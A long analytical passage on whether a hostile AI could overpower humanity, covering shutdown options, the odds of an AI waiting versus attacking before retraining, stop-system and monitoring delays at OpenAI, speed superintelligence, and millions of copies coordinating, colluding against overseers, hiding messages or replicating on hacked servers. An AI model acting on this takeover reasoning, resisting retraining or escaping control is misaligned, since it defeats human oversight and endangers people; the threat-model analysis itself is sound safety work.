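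Control of the hardware may also be less of an advantage than it seems. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and that a rogue AI could try to copy itself to any servers it could reach. Stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the think tank RAND, examined three options: such a shutdown, high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and specialised AI tools that would fight the rogue system. The first two would do great damage to the people using them. Leaders might hesitate to use them until they were certain of the threat, and by then the measures might no longer be enough.

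People's advantage is greatest if they discover the danger early, and titotal's argument depends heavily on this. They would also have to work out what they were fighting, whereas a chess player who is a queen up already knows that the game has begun and who the opponent is. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible, so that they could shape an international response.

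### Whether an AI could wait for better odds

Some of titotal's readers replied that the AI would never start the game a queen down. One wrote that a hostile AI "isn't going to politely announce itself at its weakest position". It would behave well until it was strong enough to win, and in the meantime people might give it much of what it needed by putting AI in charge of more factories, computer networks and weapons. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs no more capable than humans could eventually outnumber us and control more resources.

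The forum essay *Can the AI afford to wait* points out that waiting is also risky for an AI, because developers may retrain it in a way that changes its goals, or abandon it for a newer model. An AI that wanted to achieve its present goals would have to weigh that risk against its improving chances of winning, and might attack before it was ready.

Suppose an AI would have a 10% chance of winning if it attacked now, 20% in a year and 40% in two years. Each year there is a chance q that its developers change its goals or replace it. If it plans to wait two years, its overall chance of success is (1 − q)² × 40%. That is about 20% if q is 30%, which is better than attacking now, but only about 6% if q is 60%, which is worse. With these numbers, the AI should wait only if q is below 50%.

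Retraining and replacing models often could therefore push a hostile AI into acting while humans still had a large lead. The effect would be much weaker if each new model had nearly the same goals as the last, because the old one could let its successor act instead. The essay also considers whether an AI might learn to protect its goals during training. If it could do that before it was able to win a conflict, it would have much less reason to hurry.

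The essay's readers disagreed about how carefully such an AI would choose when to attack. One thought a premature attack very likely, mainly because the AI would be overconfident. Another expected any system with more than about a 5% chance of taking over to behave quite rationally, though less capable systems might act recklessly earlier. A third argued that an AI without the power to defeat everyone else would have better options than violence and could pursue its goals more openly.

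A premature attack would probably be the best kind for humanity to face, although even a failed one could kill many people. It would also give a warning that a patient AI would not. But waiting doesn't guarantee the AI better odds, since defenders can use the same years to improve their monitoring, secure their computers and limit what they hand over to AI. Whether humanity's head start grows or shrinks depends partly on whether people take such precautions before they know they need them.

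## How faster thinking leaves too little time to respond

In the chess games at rook odds, the humans seemed to gain several hundred Elo points, perhaps as many as 600, by playing slowly rather than at blitz speed. A speed superintelligence would have extra thinking time in every contest, because it could think for days while its opponents thought for an hour. Outside chess, it also would not have to wait for them to move.

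In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks faster than a human but no better. He imagined people confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over a few years of the prisoners' time, he thought, they would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Two years for a prisoner would be about a minute for the masters. Vinge suspected that there are limits to what speed alone can achieve, since a dog's mind might run very fast for a thousand years without reaching a single human insight. But the prisoners in his example only need to be about as clever as their masters to escape.

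### Response time

Defenders who want to stop a plan have to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and then do it. Their response time is the total for all four steps, counted from the first sign of the plan that they could have noticed. Call the four times n, u, d and a, and let P be the time from that same first sign until no response would work any more. The defence can succeed only if

n + u + d + a < P.

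The universality thesis guarantees only that u is finite.

Suppose an AI thinks 50 times as fast as the officials reviewing its proposal. If the review takes 30 days, the AI gets 1,500 days of thinking done, or about four years' worth. Because it doesn't need to sleep, this comes to 36,000 hours, which would take a person working full time 18 years. Adding reviewers would not shorten the review in proportion. The guide *Superintelligence 5* points out that a person who worked ten times faster would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one.

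The same multiplication works for any delay:

| Delay | Thinking time at 50 times human speed | At 100 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 29 minutes | 58 minutes | 4 days |
| 30 minutes | 25 hours | 2 days | 7 months |
| 2.5 hours | 5 days | 10 days | almost 3 years |
| 30 days | 4 years | 8 years | about 820 years |

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026), which describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Output also stops if the system goes down. A job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model, and the system denies permission after a stop order. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the delay occurs because the servers keep a temporary copy of earlier permissions, and OpenAI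 is trying to make stopping immediate.

An AI running at 100 times human speed could do about an hour's worth of human thinking between the order and the halt. That may be of little use to it, because it might not know about the order and might have nothing useful to do unless it had prepared something earlier. The delays before the order are a bigger problem, because they can be much longer and the AI can act throughout them.

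For these earlier steps, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and a run stops if staff can't clear the alert in that window, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Real responses can take longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that got online from a training environment in September 2026. An alert came after about 12 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If someone had ordered a halt on acknowledging the alert, and the 35-second system had carried it out, the whole response would have taken under 16 minutes, with about three quarters of that time spent noticing the behaviour.

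The rule that a run stops unless staff clear it saves time because it moves the decision to before the emergency. Organisations usually think more slowly than the people in them, but they can react quickly when they have done their thinking in advance. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can intervene at once because the company may have spent months or years working out its procedures. Defenders could prepare in the same way for many kinds of attack, though they would have to accept false alarms. They would still have to think at human speed about any attack that nobody had foreseen, and an AI with years of thinking time could look for such an attack.

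### Where the speed figures come from

The figure of 10,000 comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They explain it in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A transistor, the basic switch in a computer chip, can flip billions of times a second. A neuron, by their account, fires at most about a hundred times a second. Even at one billion flips, the transistor is ten million times faster, which is also Bostrom's figure for the parts of a digital mind compared with neurons. Yudkowsky and Soares then suppose that a computer needs 1,000 flips, one after another, to do the work of a single firing:

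(1,000,000,000 flips per second ÷ 1,000 flips per firing) ÷ 100 firings per second = 10,000.

They count only the transistor flips that must happen in sequence, because a chip can do the rest in parallel. They intend 1,000 as a generous estimate. It would be enough even if a neuron's signal passed through 999 interactions, each changing the signal's strength in a way that depended on the earlier ones.

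As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, the calculation covers the signal a neuron sends but not the processing that determines whether it fires. Nobody knows how many steps that processing takes, although they would be surprised if it took many more than 1,000 in a row. Some neurons also fire several hundred times a second, which would cut the ratio to a few thousand. But even if the estimate were 100 times too high, a machine could still think 100 times faster than a person.

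The argument is fairly good evidence that physics allows very fast minds, but much weaker evidence about the AI systems that companies will build in the next few years. Yudkowsky and Soares are imagining circuits designed to do human-style thinking as directly as possible. A present-day language model has to fetch a vast number of stored values from memory for every word it writes, so fast transistors don't guarantee that it thinks fast. If a model writes 25 words a second on a chip that ticks a billion times a second, the chip ticks 40 million times per word.

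In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expected powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, based on the speed of existing models. Models at that time could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20 seconds. If a page has 500 words, a typical reader needs about two minutes to read it and a typist at 40 words a minute needs more than 12 minutes to type it, so the models were reading about 60 times faster than people and writing nearly 40 times faster. Amodei added that larger models tend to be slower and better chips tend to make them faster, and that these effects had roughly cancelled out, so there was no sign of speeds climbing towards 10,000 times human speed.

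Even if a model writes 40 times as fast as a person, it won't necessarily finish its work 40 times sooner. Models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model needs ten times as many words as a person to reach the same conclusion, it gets there only four times as fast. It also has to wait for other things to happen.

Suppose a programmer takes four hours to fix a fault, made up of three hours of thinking and typing and one hour of waiting for tests to run. An AI that does the thinking and typing 50 times faster needs less than four minutes for them, but the tests still take an hour. It finishes in about 64 minutes, which is less than four times faster than the programmer. In general, if a task needs h hours of human-speed thought and w hours of waiting, a mind s times faster takes

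h/s + w

hours to finish it. Computer scientists know this as a version of Amdahl's law. Raising the AI's speed from 50 to 10,000 would save less than four minutes on the whole job. For tasks like this one, the dispute over whether AIs will think 100 or 10,000 times faster than people hardly matters. It matters a great deal for tasks that are nearly all thought.

### Trading races

Stock markets offer the best measurements of what speed is worth when everyone understands the contest. Suppose a firm is offering to sell shares in a company for £10.00, and a market move in Chicago makes them worth £10.01. The firm hurries to cancel its offer while other firms hurry to accept it. The exchange processes messages in order of arrival, so the firm whose message arrives first ends up a penny a share better off. Economists call this latency arbitrage. The losing firms see the same news as the winner,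 know what it means, and understand how they lost.

Exchange records normally leave out failed orders, so for a long time nobody could count these races or see who had lost them. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) used data that included the failures in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering the 350 largest companies on the UK market over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

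Each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day in its shares, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by between five and ten millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, at least 20,000 times as long. Races made up about 22% of all trading in these companies' shares, and six firms won 82% of them. The slower traders mostly took part by having their out-of-date offers accepted, and participants outside the six firms had made 58% of the offers taken in races.

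An average race was worth only about £2, but together the races came to roughly £1,050 per company per day. Extending the London results to other countries, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. Their estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on the assumptions.

In these races, understanding is useless if it comes even a few millionths of a second late. We can learn less from them about thinking, because engineers write the trading programs in advance and the programs only react during the race. A speed superintelligence could also invent a new tactic in the middle of a contest.

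The fastest stock traders win only a small prize in each race, and slower traders allow for their losses by charging a little more for their services, so the winners do not end up owning the market. Speed would be far more dangerous in a contest where a single win could decide the whole outcome, or where the winner could use each prize to win a larger one.

The exchange could also remove the advantage by gathering orders over a short interval and processing them together, so that a trader would gain nothing by arriving ten millionths of a second early. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. But the firms that profit from the races have good reason to oppose the change, so understanding the problem and knowing a remedy have not been enough to end the races.

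People who control the rules of other contests could use delays in a similar way. For example, a bank that holds every large transfer for a day removes the advantage of submitting one a second sooner. An AI running at 100 times human speed could do 100 days' worth of human thinking during that day, and it might use the time to look for a bank without the rule. But the delay would at least give the bank's staff time to notice the transfer and cancel it.

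Machines can also beat people in physical contests of speed. In April 2025, an autonomous drone built by a team from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi. The human pilots could see the course and knew what a fast lap required, but they could not fly the course as quickly. A drone race on a fixed course tests quick, accurate control and has little to do with planning a war.

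### What faster thinking can't speed up

Many plans depend on processes that faster thinking can't speed up. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, made this objection in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, named after the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thinking about it. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper. Somebody would have to do experiments, and thinking faster wouldn't make the cells live any faster. David Deutsch doubts that AIs could rapidly improve their own hardware for the same reason.

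Amodei compares intelligence to the pilots in an air force, where hiring more of them doesn't help once there are no more planes. He lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system:

- The outside world has its own speed. Experiments on cells and animals take time, as do building hardware and communicating with people, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may not exist. Physicists have plenty of theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
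- Some systems are chaotic, like AI Impacts' pinball machine, so more computing power hardly helps anyone predict them.
- People impose constraints, including laws, clinical trials and unwillingness to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits that nobody can break, such as the speed of light.

A hostile AI could ignore some human constraints, for example by skipping a clinical trial. Amodei says that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or harm people, and that considering an AI willing to do so means discussing risk again. Even a hostile AI would still have to wait for a shipment to arrive or for an employee to open an email.

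How much these limits affect a contest depends on how much of the plan consists of waiting. Suppose two plans each need 1,000 hours of human-speed thought, and defenders could notice either one from the start.

| Waiting the plan requires | Total time at human speed | At 100 times human speed | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 42 days | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| 30 days | 72 days | 30 days | 30 days |

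Defenders who need a week to respond could stop both plans if the planner thought at human speed. If it thought at 100 times human speed, they would be far too late to stop the first plan but could still stop the second with three weeks to spare. Thinking even faster would not change either result.

Plans that need new science, new factories or large numbers of robots fall into the second group. People would have many chances to intervene if an AI first had to invent, test and manufacture a weapon, win over a parliament, or take control of a large company by legal means. These limits make it much less plausible that a superintelligence could think for an afternoon and then remake the world with technology nobody has built.

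Plans carried out on computers are much closer to the first group. An AI might break into a system through a known flaw, copy itself to another server, move money or delete backups. It would still have to wait for computers to respond, but not for long. Suppose a distant server takes a tenth of a second to answer. A mind running 10,000 times faster than ours could do about 17 minutes' worth of thinking during each wait. Even if it waited for each reply before sending the next request, it could make 10,000 requests in about 17 minutes of real time. People would have to notice, understand and respond within that time.

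Some plans would also use people and equipment already in place. Deceiving one employee into opening a door takes a few minutes, even if changing the whole company's security policy would take much longer. An AI that already controlled a factory or a fleet of vehicles would not need to spend time building them. As people connect more of the physical world to AI systems, a hostile plan would require less waiting.

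Even if physical limits force a plan to take a month, defenders can use only the time left after they notice it. If the 30-day plan stayed hidden for its first 27 days, defenders who needed a week to respond would have three days left and would fail. A laboratory experiment that is part of the plan may look like any other, and the people carrying it out may not know what it is for.

A fast thinker can also reduce the number of slow steps. Suppose a project needs 20 two-week experiments in a row, or 40 weeks in all. If more careful analysis of each result cut the number to eight, the project would take 16 weeks. Amodei argues that many important discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. He expects the outside world to limit intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence to get around more and more of those limits later. But even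 the best planner would have to wait two weeks for the first result, and run another experiment if that result was ambiguous.

Waiting for an experiment to finish gives the faster side time to prepare. During a two-week experiment, a mind that thinks at 100 times human speed has the equivalent of almost four years to plan for each possible result and for interference. Much of that thinking may be of little use without new information. Still, defenders who discovered the plan late would have to improvise against an opponent that had already considered most of their likely responses.

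The limits also slow defenders. They may need to test a vaccine, replace damaged computers or get several governments to agree, and none of these goes faster just because the need is urgent. In the response-time model, human institutions can make d very large even when everyone understands the problem perfectly. Giving defenders their own fast AI systems could shorten n and u, but it would not by itself make a cabinet meet sooner or a factory produce more.

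Physical limits therefore favour whichever side has less to build. If an AI needs a year to construct its weapons and people can stop it by cutting the power to one building, the delay is an excellent defence. But delay hurts the defenders if the AI can wreck an electrical transformer in seconds and a manufacturer needs a year to replace it. Before any conflict begins, people can require someone to turn a valve or throw a switch by hand before a dangerous machine will run, which forces a fast opponent to wait for a human. They can also stock spare transformers, so that a repair takes days instead of a year.

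## What many coordinated copies add

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, and each copy can do a different job. AIs no cleverer than people might therefore still win a conflict if there were enough of them. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a well-known version of this argument on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022.

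Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, even though they are no more intelligent than we are and have no bodies on Earth. A large population of AIs would be in much the same position, and could earn money, recruit human allies, rent computers, operate machines remotely and design weapons.

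Karnofsky assumes that an AI can do any job a person can do from a computer. He also assumes that training the AI takes far more computing than running it, so its owner can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Finally, he asks readers to grant that, "for some weird reason", the copies all work together to overthrow humanity.

### How many copies there could be

The number of copies that can run for a year is the amount of computing used in training, divided by the amount one copy uses in a year. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that a copy uses 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so a copy uses about 3.2 × 10^21 operations in that time, and

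10^30 ÷ (3.2 × 10^21) ≈ 3 × 10^8,

or about 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, reserves included, and about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the inputs, which Karnofsky adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. According to his footnotes, 10^14 is a tenth of the report's central estimate of the computing needed to run such an AI, and 10^30 is ten times its central estimate of the computing available for training in 2036. Using both central estimates would give 3 million copies. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions as a whole would give more copies than his, because they involve a larger training run at a later date.

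The result is also in copy-years, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the original training took. If it took 100 days, the same computers could run about 1.2 billion copies for 100 days. If it took two years, they could run about 160 million for two years.

AI companies seldom publish the inputs for their newest models, but a common rule of thumb gives a rough estimate, as of 2026, of how many copies of a model could run on the computing used to train it. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), training takes about six operations per token and writing takes about two. The computing used in training could therefore write about three tokens for every token the model trained on, regardless of the number of weights. If a model trained on 100 trillion tokens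 and each copy writes 50 tokens a second, that is enough to run about 190,000 copies for a year.

Those two inputs are guesses, and the rule leaves out the computing that models use to practise by trial and error and the reading that copies do as they work, so the answer could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, it differs from Karnofsky's figure because he assumed that training takes far more computing. A model of this kind with a trillion weights would need 10^14 operations a second to run, as he assumed, but only 6 × 10^26 operations to train, about 1,700 times fewer than he assumed.

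Judging by prices, hundreds of millions of copies also seem a long way off. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, gave programming tasks to three generations of an OpenAI model. With all three priced at the oldest one's list prices, a copy working alone cost about $5.40 to $8.70 an hour. At those rates, running one copy nonstop for a year would cost $48,000 to $76,000, and 300 million copies would cost $14 trillion to $23 trillion. A company using its own computers would pay less, but even a tenth of that would be more than $1 trillion.

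Thousands of copies can already work on one problem at the same time. According to Smithsonian's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move. An agent is a copy that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as a code editor. In less than four days, the agents did as many hours of work as one copy running for about 100 years.

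Karnofsky thinks the copies that fit on the training computers would be only a starting point. Those copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had, so there might soon be billions of them. This could happen only if the copies were as useful as skilled workers and someone could build new computers fast enough to meet demand.

### Workers that nobody has to train

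If 300 million people were hired at once, they would not be much use until they had been trained and organised. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies would avoid most of this trouble. If one AI becomes an outstanding engineer, its owner can have a thousand equally good engineers as soon as there are computers to run them. Giving a thousand human engineers ten years' experience each takes 10,000 years of work in total, but the AI has to be trained only once. That makes it worth giving the AI far more training than anyone would give a single employee.

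The owner could also copy a whole team that works well together, or a good manager. Patel imagines copies of one chief executive replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every piece of code and handling every negotiation. A central AI would then absorb what all its copies had learned. People have to teach each other what they know, which can take decades, and much of a company's knowledge is lost when its staff leave. Patel is only "25% sure" that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

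Developers can already copy an AI model instantly, and each copy has the same skill. They can also do a kind of mass retraining that no human workforce could match. According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, OpenAI finished training a better version of the model during the Navier-Stokes project and switched the agents to it while they were working.

Shared memory is much less advanced. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude that spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Each copy began a session knowing nothing about the project and spent a lot of time learning about it from notes that earlier copies had left. Copies still communicate mostly through written notes, but Patel expects future ones to exchange their internal states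 directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

### Work that copies can't share

Adding workers helps only with the parts of a job that they can do at the same time. If a fraction p of the work can be split up in this way and n copies share it equally, Amdahl's law gives the most they can speed up the whole job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

A job might take one copy 100 hours, five of which are spent on steps that must happen one after another. A hundred copies could finish the other 95 hours of work in 57 minutes, but the whole job would still take almost six hours. A million copies would need just over five hours, and no number of copies could make the job more than 20 times faster.

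| Copies | Half the work can be split | 95% can be split | 99.9% can be split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 times faster | 6.9 times | 9.9 times |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 999 |

These are upper limits, because the formula assumes the copies spend no time dividing the work or combining the results. Only faster thinking could shorten the five hours of sequential steps, and only if those steps consisted of thought.

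The law applies to a job of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also discusses a reply to it, Gustafson's law, which holds that extra workers can take on more problems in the same time instead of finishing one problem sooner. This may matter more in a conflict. Ten thousand copies could each look for a weakness in a different organisation's network, without waiting for one another. If each had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be above 99.99%. An attacker who needs only one success can therefore benefit from a very large number of copies, even if they are bad at working together.

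### How well teams of copies work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of task. It tested four ways of organising a team, from no communication at all to a coordinator plus direct contact between agents. The table compares the worst and best of the four with a single agent.

| Task | Worst team | Best team |
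|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Running commands on a computer | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

A financial question is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news while another goes through a company's official filings and a third looks at its operations. With a coordinator to combine their findings, the success rate rose from 35% to 63%. Minecraft tasks are harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent asked to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone and made the wall. A team used up its budget on messages after assigning one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, although neither job needed its own agent. Across all the tasks, the average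 effect of using a team was −0.3%.

Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member had less. That is a fair way to test whether teamwork itself helps, but an AI with plenty of spare computers would not have to divide a fixed budget among its copies. The teams were also small, with at most four agents.

How much the copies gain from working together depends heavily on how they organise the work. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave programming jobs to teams of up to five identical agents. The median run was 1.36 times as fast as a single agent when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, but only 0.88 times as fast when the agents chose their own. The self-assigning agents overwrote one another's files and started tasks before the earlier steps were ready. Their median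 number of failed tests was 19, against four when the researchers assigned the work.

The software company Cursor had the same trouble on a larger scale. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents with equal status got about as much done as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult tasks, since none was responsible for them. Cursor then had some agents create tasks and others only carry them out. Hundreds of agents organized this way worked on a single web browser for almost a week and wrote over a million lines of code. In July 2026, Lin reported in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that better coordination had produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the earlier cost.

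Other 2026 results are mixed. *AutoSwarm* (2026) describes a system that gives agents clearer responsibilities and checks their work when they hand it over. The system raised three models' completion rates on long programming tasks by an average of 12.5 percentage points. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent processed the least text in teams of about eight, and larger teams were less efficient.

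Lyu and colleagues found that letting a main agent delegate to as many as 20 others improved scores on randomly chosen programming tasks by only about one to five percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. For the same money, a single agent did at least as well. The team helped more on hard tasks, partly because a single agent tended to stop checking its work too soon. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single agent passed 47% of the tests and a team passed 77%. With one extra sentence telling it to study the original program first, a single agent passed 75%. The newest model passed 88% without help, and a team added two points.

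Large teams of agents have done much better in mathematics. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one that a computer can check line by line. Dozens of agents had written the first such proof two months earlier. The Navier-Stokes project also divided well among groups of agents. According to noze, OpenAI assigned some groups to prove that solutions to the equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they don't, since nobody knew which was true. When about 100 agents solved an easier related problem, OpenAI moved computing power to the main problem and gave their solution to the groups working on it.

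Companies are more likely to publicise their successes, and none of these projects shows how far a smaller team would have got. Lyu and colleagues also note that mathematics and the search for software flaws suit large teams because the work divides easily and a correct result is easy to recognise. Parts of an attack on computer networks would have both features. A plan to take over a country probably wouldn't, because many of its steps would depend on earlier ones and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Naam (2026) doubts that large groups of agents will make AI dramatically more capable.

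### Shared blind spots

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Carlini's 16 agents worked well while their compiler had many separate faults to fix. When they tried to make it compile Linux, a large operating system, every agent hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, which let each agent look for faults in a different part of the system.

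Shared mistakes also limit how much copies gain by checking one another. Suppose a model can never recognise 5% of the flaws in its plans, and each copy has an independent 10% chance of missing any other flaw. One copy would miss 14.5% of all flaws. Three copies checking separately would miss 5.1%, and a million copies would still miss 5%.

Giving copies different instructions can help. Scientific American reports that combining many AIs that communicate with one another is a known way to reduce false proofs. It also reports that OpenAI told a model to use up to 64 agents on another hard problem, which the model solved. But different instructions may not produce different ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 agents, about two thirds of them running on Claude models, wrote research and reviewed one another's work. The agents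 checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas.

Human crowds have more variety to draw on than copies do. In spring 2025, Magnus Carlsen played chess against the users of Chess.com, who chose each move by vote. There were 143,000 voters, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025). The game began from a shuffled starting position and lasted more than six weeks. Carlsen gained a small advantage but couldn't make use of it, and the crowd forced a draw, which hardly any of the voters could have expected to do alone.

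Numbers were only part of the reason. The crowd had expert advisers and up to a day to choose each move, and no second crowd played without these advantages for comparison. An earlier game suggests the advisers mattered a great deal. In 1999 about 50,000 people voted on moves against Garry Kasparov. A few strong young players did most of the analysis, with help from chess engines, and made it a close game. At a key moment the voters rejected these players' best advice, and Kasparov won.

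Voting makes a group more consistent, whether its usual judgement is good or bad. If each of 143,000 independent voters has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two moves, the majority will almost certainly choose it, but at 45% the majority will almost certainly choose the worse one. Good advisers can raise voters' chances from 45% to 55%. A million copies of one model would vote much more alike than a million people, so polling them all might be little better than asking one.

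### Whether copies would act together

Karnofsky compares hostile AIs to people in a country close to revolution. They mostly behave until they see a chance to act together, and then start fighting very quickly. For the same reason, he doubts that spreading AI among many owners would protect anyone. He says little about how the AIs would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to each other.

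Copies would probably find it easier to coordinate than people do. They have the same weights, so if training gave one of them a goal of its own, it probably gave the others the same goal. Each copy can also guess what the others will do by considering what it would do in their place. Companies work hard to get employees to serve the company's interests instead of their own, and Patel expects this problem to disappear within a firm of copies.

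Copies may even coordinate without planning to. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options and began to agree, although nobody rewarded them for agreeing. This suggests that agents could settle on something like a common signal without a leader. But agreeing on an arbitrary choice is much easier than joining a dangerous plot, and people also settle on conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, without sharing any larger purpose.

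Copies with the same weights can still have different aims. If each copy wants to do well at its own task, two copies negotiating for rival companies want opposite results. Copies would work together against humanity only if they cared about the same outcome in the world, whichever copy brought it about. Nobody knows which kind of goal a future AI would have.

Developers can also give copies reasons to report one another. If each member of a plot had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of reporting it, a plot with 1,000 members would stay secret about 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 members about 0.005% of the time. But copies do not decide independently, so if one would keep quiet, most of the others might too. Developers could use this similarity by inviting one copy to join a fake plot and learning from its answer how the rest would probably respond, unless the copy realised the invitation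 was a test.

People can read what today's agents write to one another. In the experiment with 936 agents, the researchers published the chat logs, about 9,500 messages. Reading everything agents write is much harder. Carlini's 16 agents produced 140 million tokens, or roughly 100 million words, in two weeks. A full-time reader would need more than three years to get through them. Human overseers would need AI to do most of the reading, and if they used copies of the same model, those copies might be part of the plot. If copies ever exchange their internal states directly, as Patel expects, there may be no messages to read.

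Karnofsky's conclusion depends heavily on the premise that the copies act together. If all 300 million do, humanity faces a hostile population larger than that of most countries. If only 1% do, the 3 million hostile copies are still a serious threat, but the other 297 million might help people find and stop them. The argument therefore works only if the great majority of copies either join the attack or stay out of it, and the calculation of how many copies could exist gives no reason to expect this.

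Karnofsky also describes a route to large numbers that avoids the problem. A single AI might break into a few servers, run copies of itself there, and use the money they earned to rent more. It would choose the copies' instructions, so they wouldn't have different employers or orders to report one another. But it would have to find the hardware itself. At the prices Lyu and colleagues paid, a million copies would cost $48 billion to $76 billion a year, which would be hard to spend unnoticed. A thousand would cost less than $80 million, an amount many ordinary companies spend on computing.

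## Why knowing an opponent's plan may not stop it

People might discover a hostile AI's plan before it acted, for example by reading messages between its copies. Governments and armies have sometimes learned a human enemy's plan in advance and still suffered a disaster. Some didn't believe the plan was real, and for others the enemy changed the plan. Some couldn't tell the true warnings from the false ones, and some understood the danger but couldn't agree on a response or carry one out.

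### Israel and the Jericho Wall plan

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israeli officials had obtained its plan more than a year earlier. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*, a reprinted New York Times report, describes a document of about 40 pages that the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". It called for rockets to send soldiers running for shelter while drones disabled the cameras and automatic guns along the border. Gunmen would then break through at 60 points and overrun the base of the division guarding Gaza. Hamas followed the plan closely during the attack.

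The officials who read the document understood it but thought it was beyond Hamas's abilities. They expected a few dozen attackers at most. In July 2023 an intelligence analyst reported that Hamas had held a day-long exercise that matched the plan. A colonel praised her analysis, called the scenario "totally imaginative" and suggested waiting patiently. Officials have since admitted privately that large reinforcements could have blunted or even prevented the attack.

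Their disbelief wasn't absurd. Armies write many plans they never use, and the analyst herself neither predicted that war was near nor disputed the common view that Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, didn't want one. Jones and Pinfold (2025) mention in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October* that the makers of *Fauda*, an Israeli thriller series, had rejected as implausible a script in which Hamas stormed the border fence.

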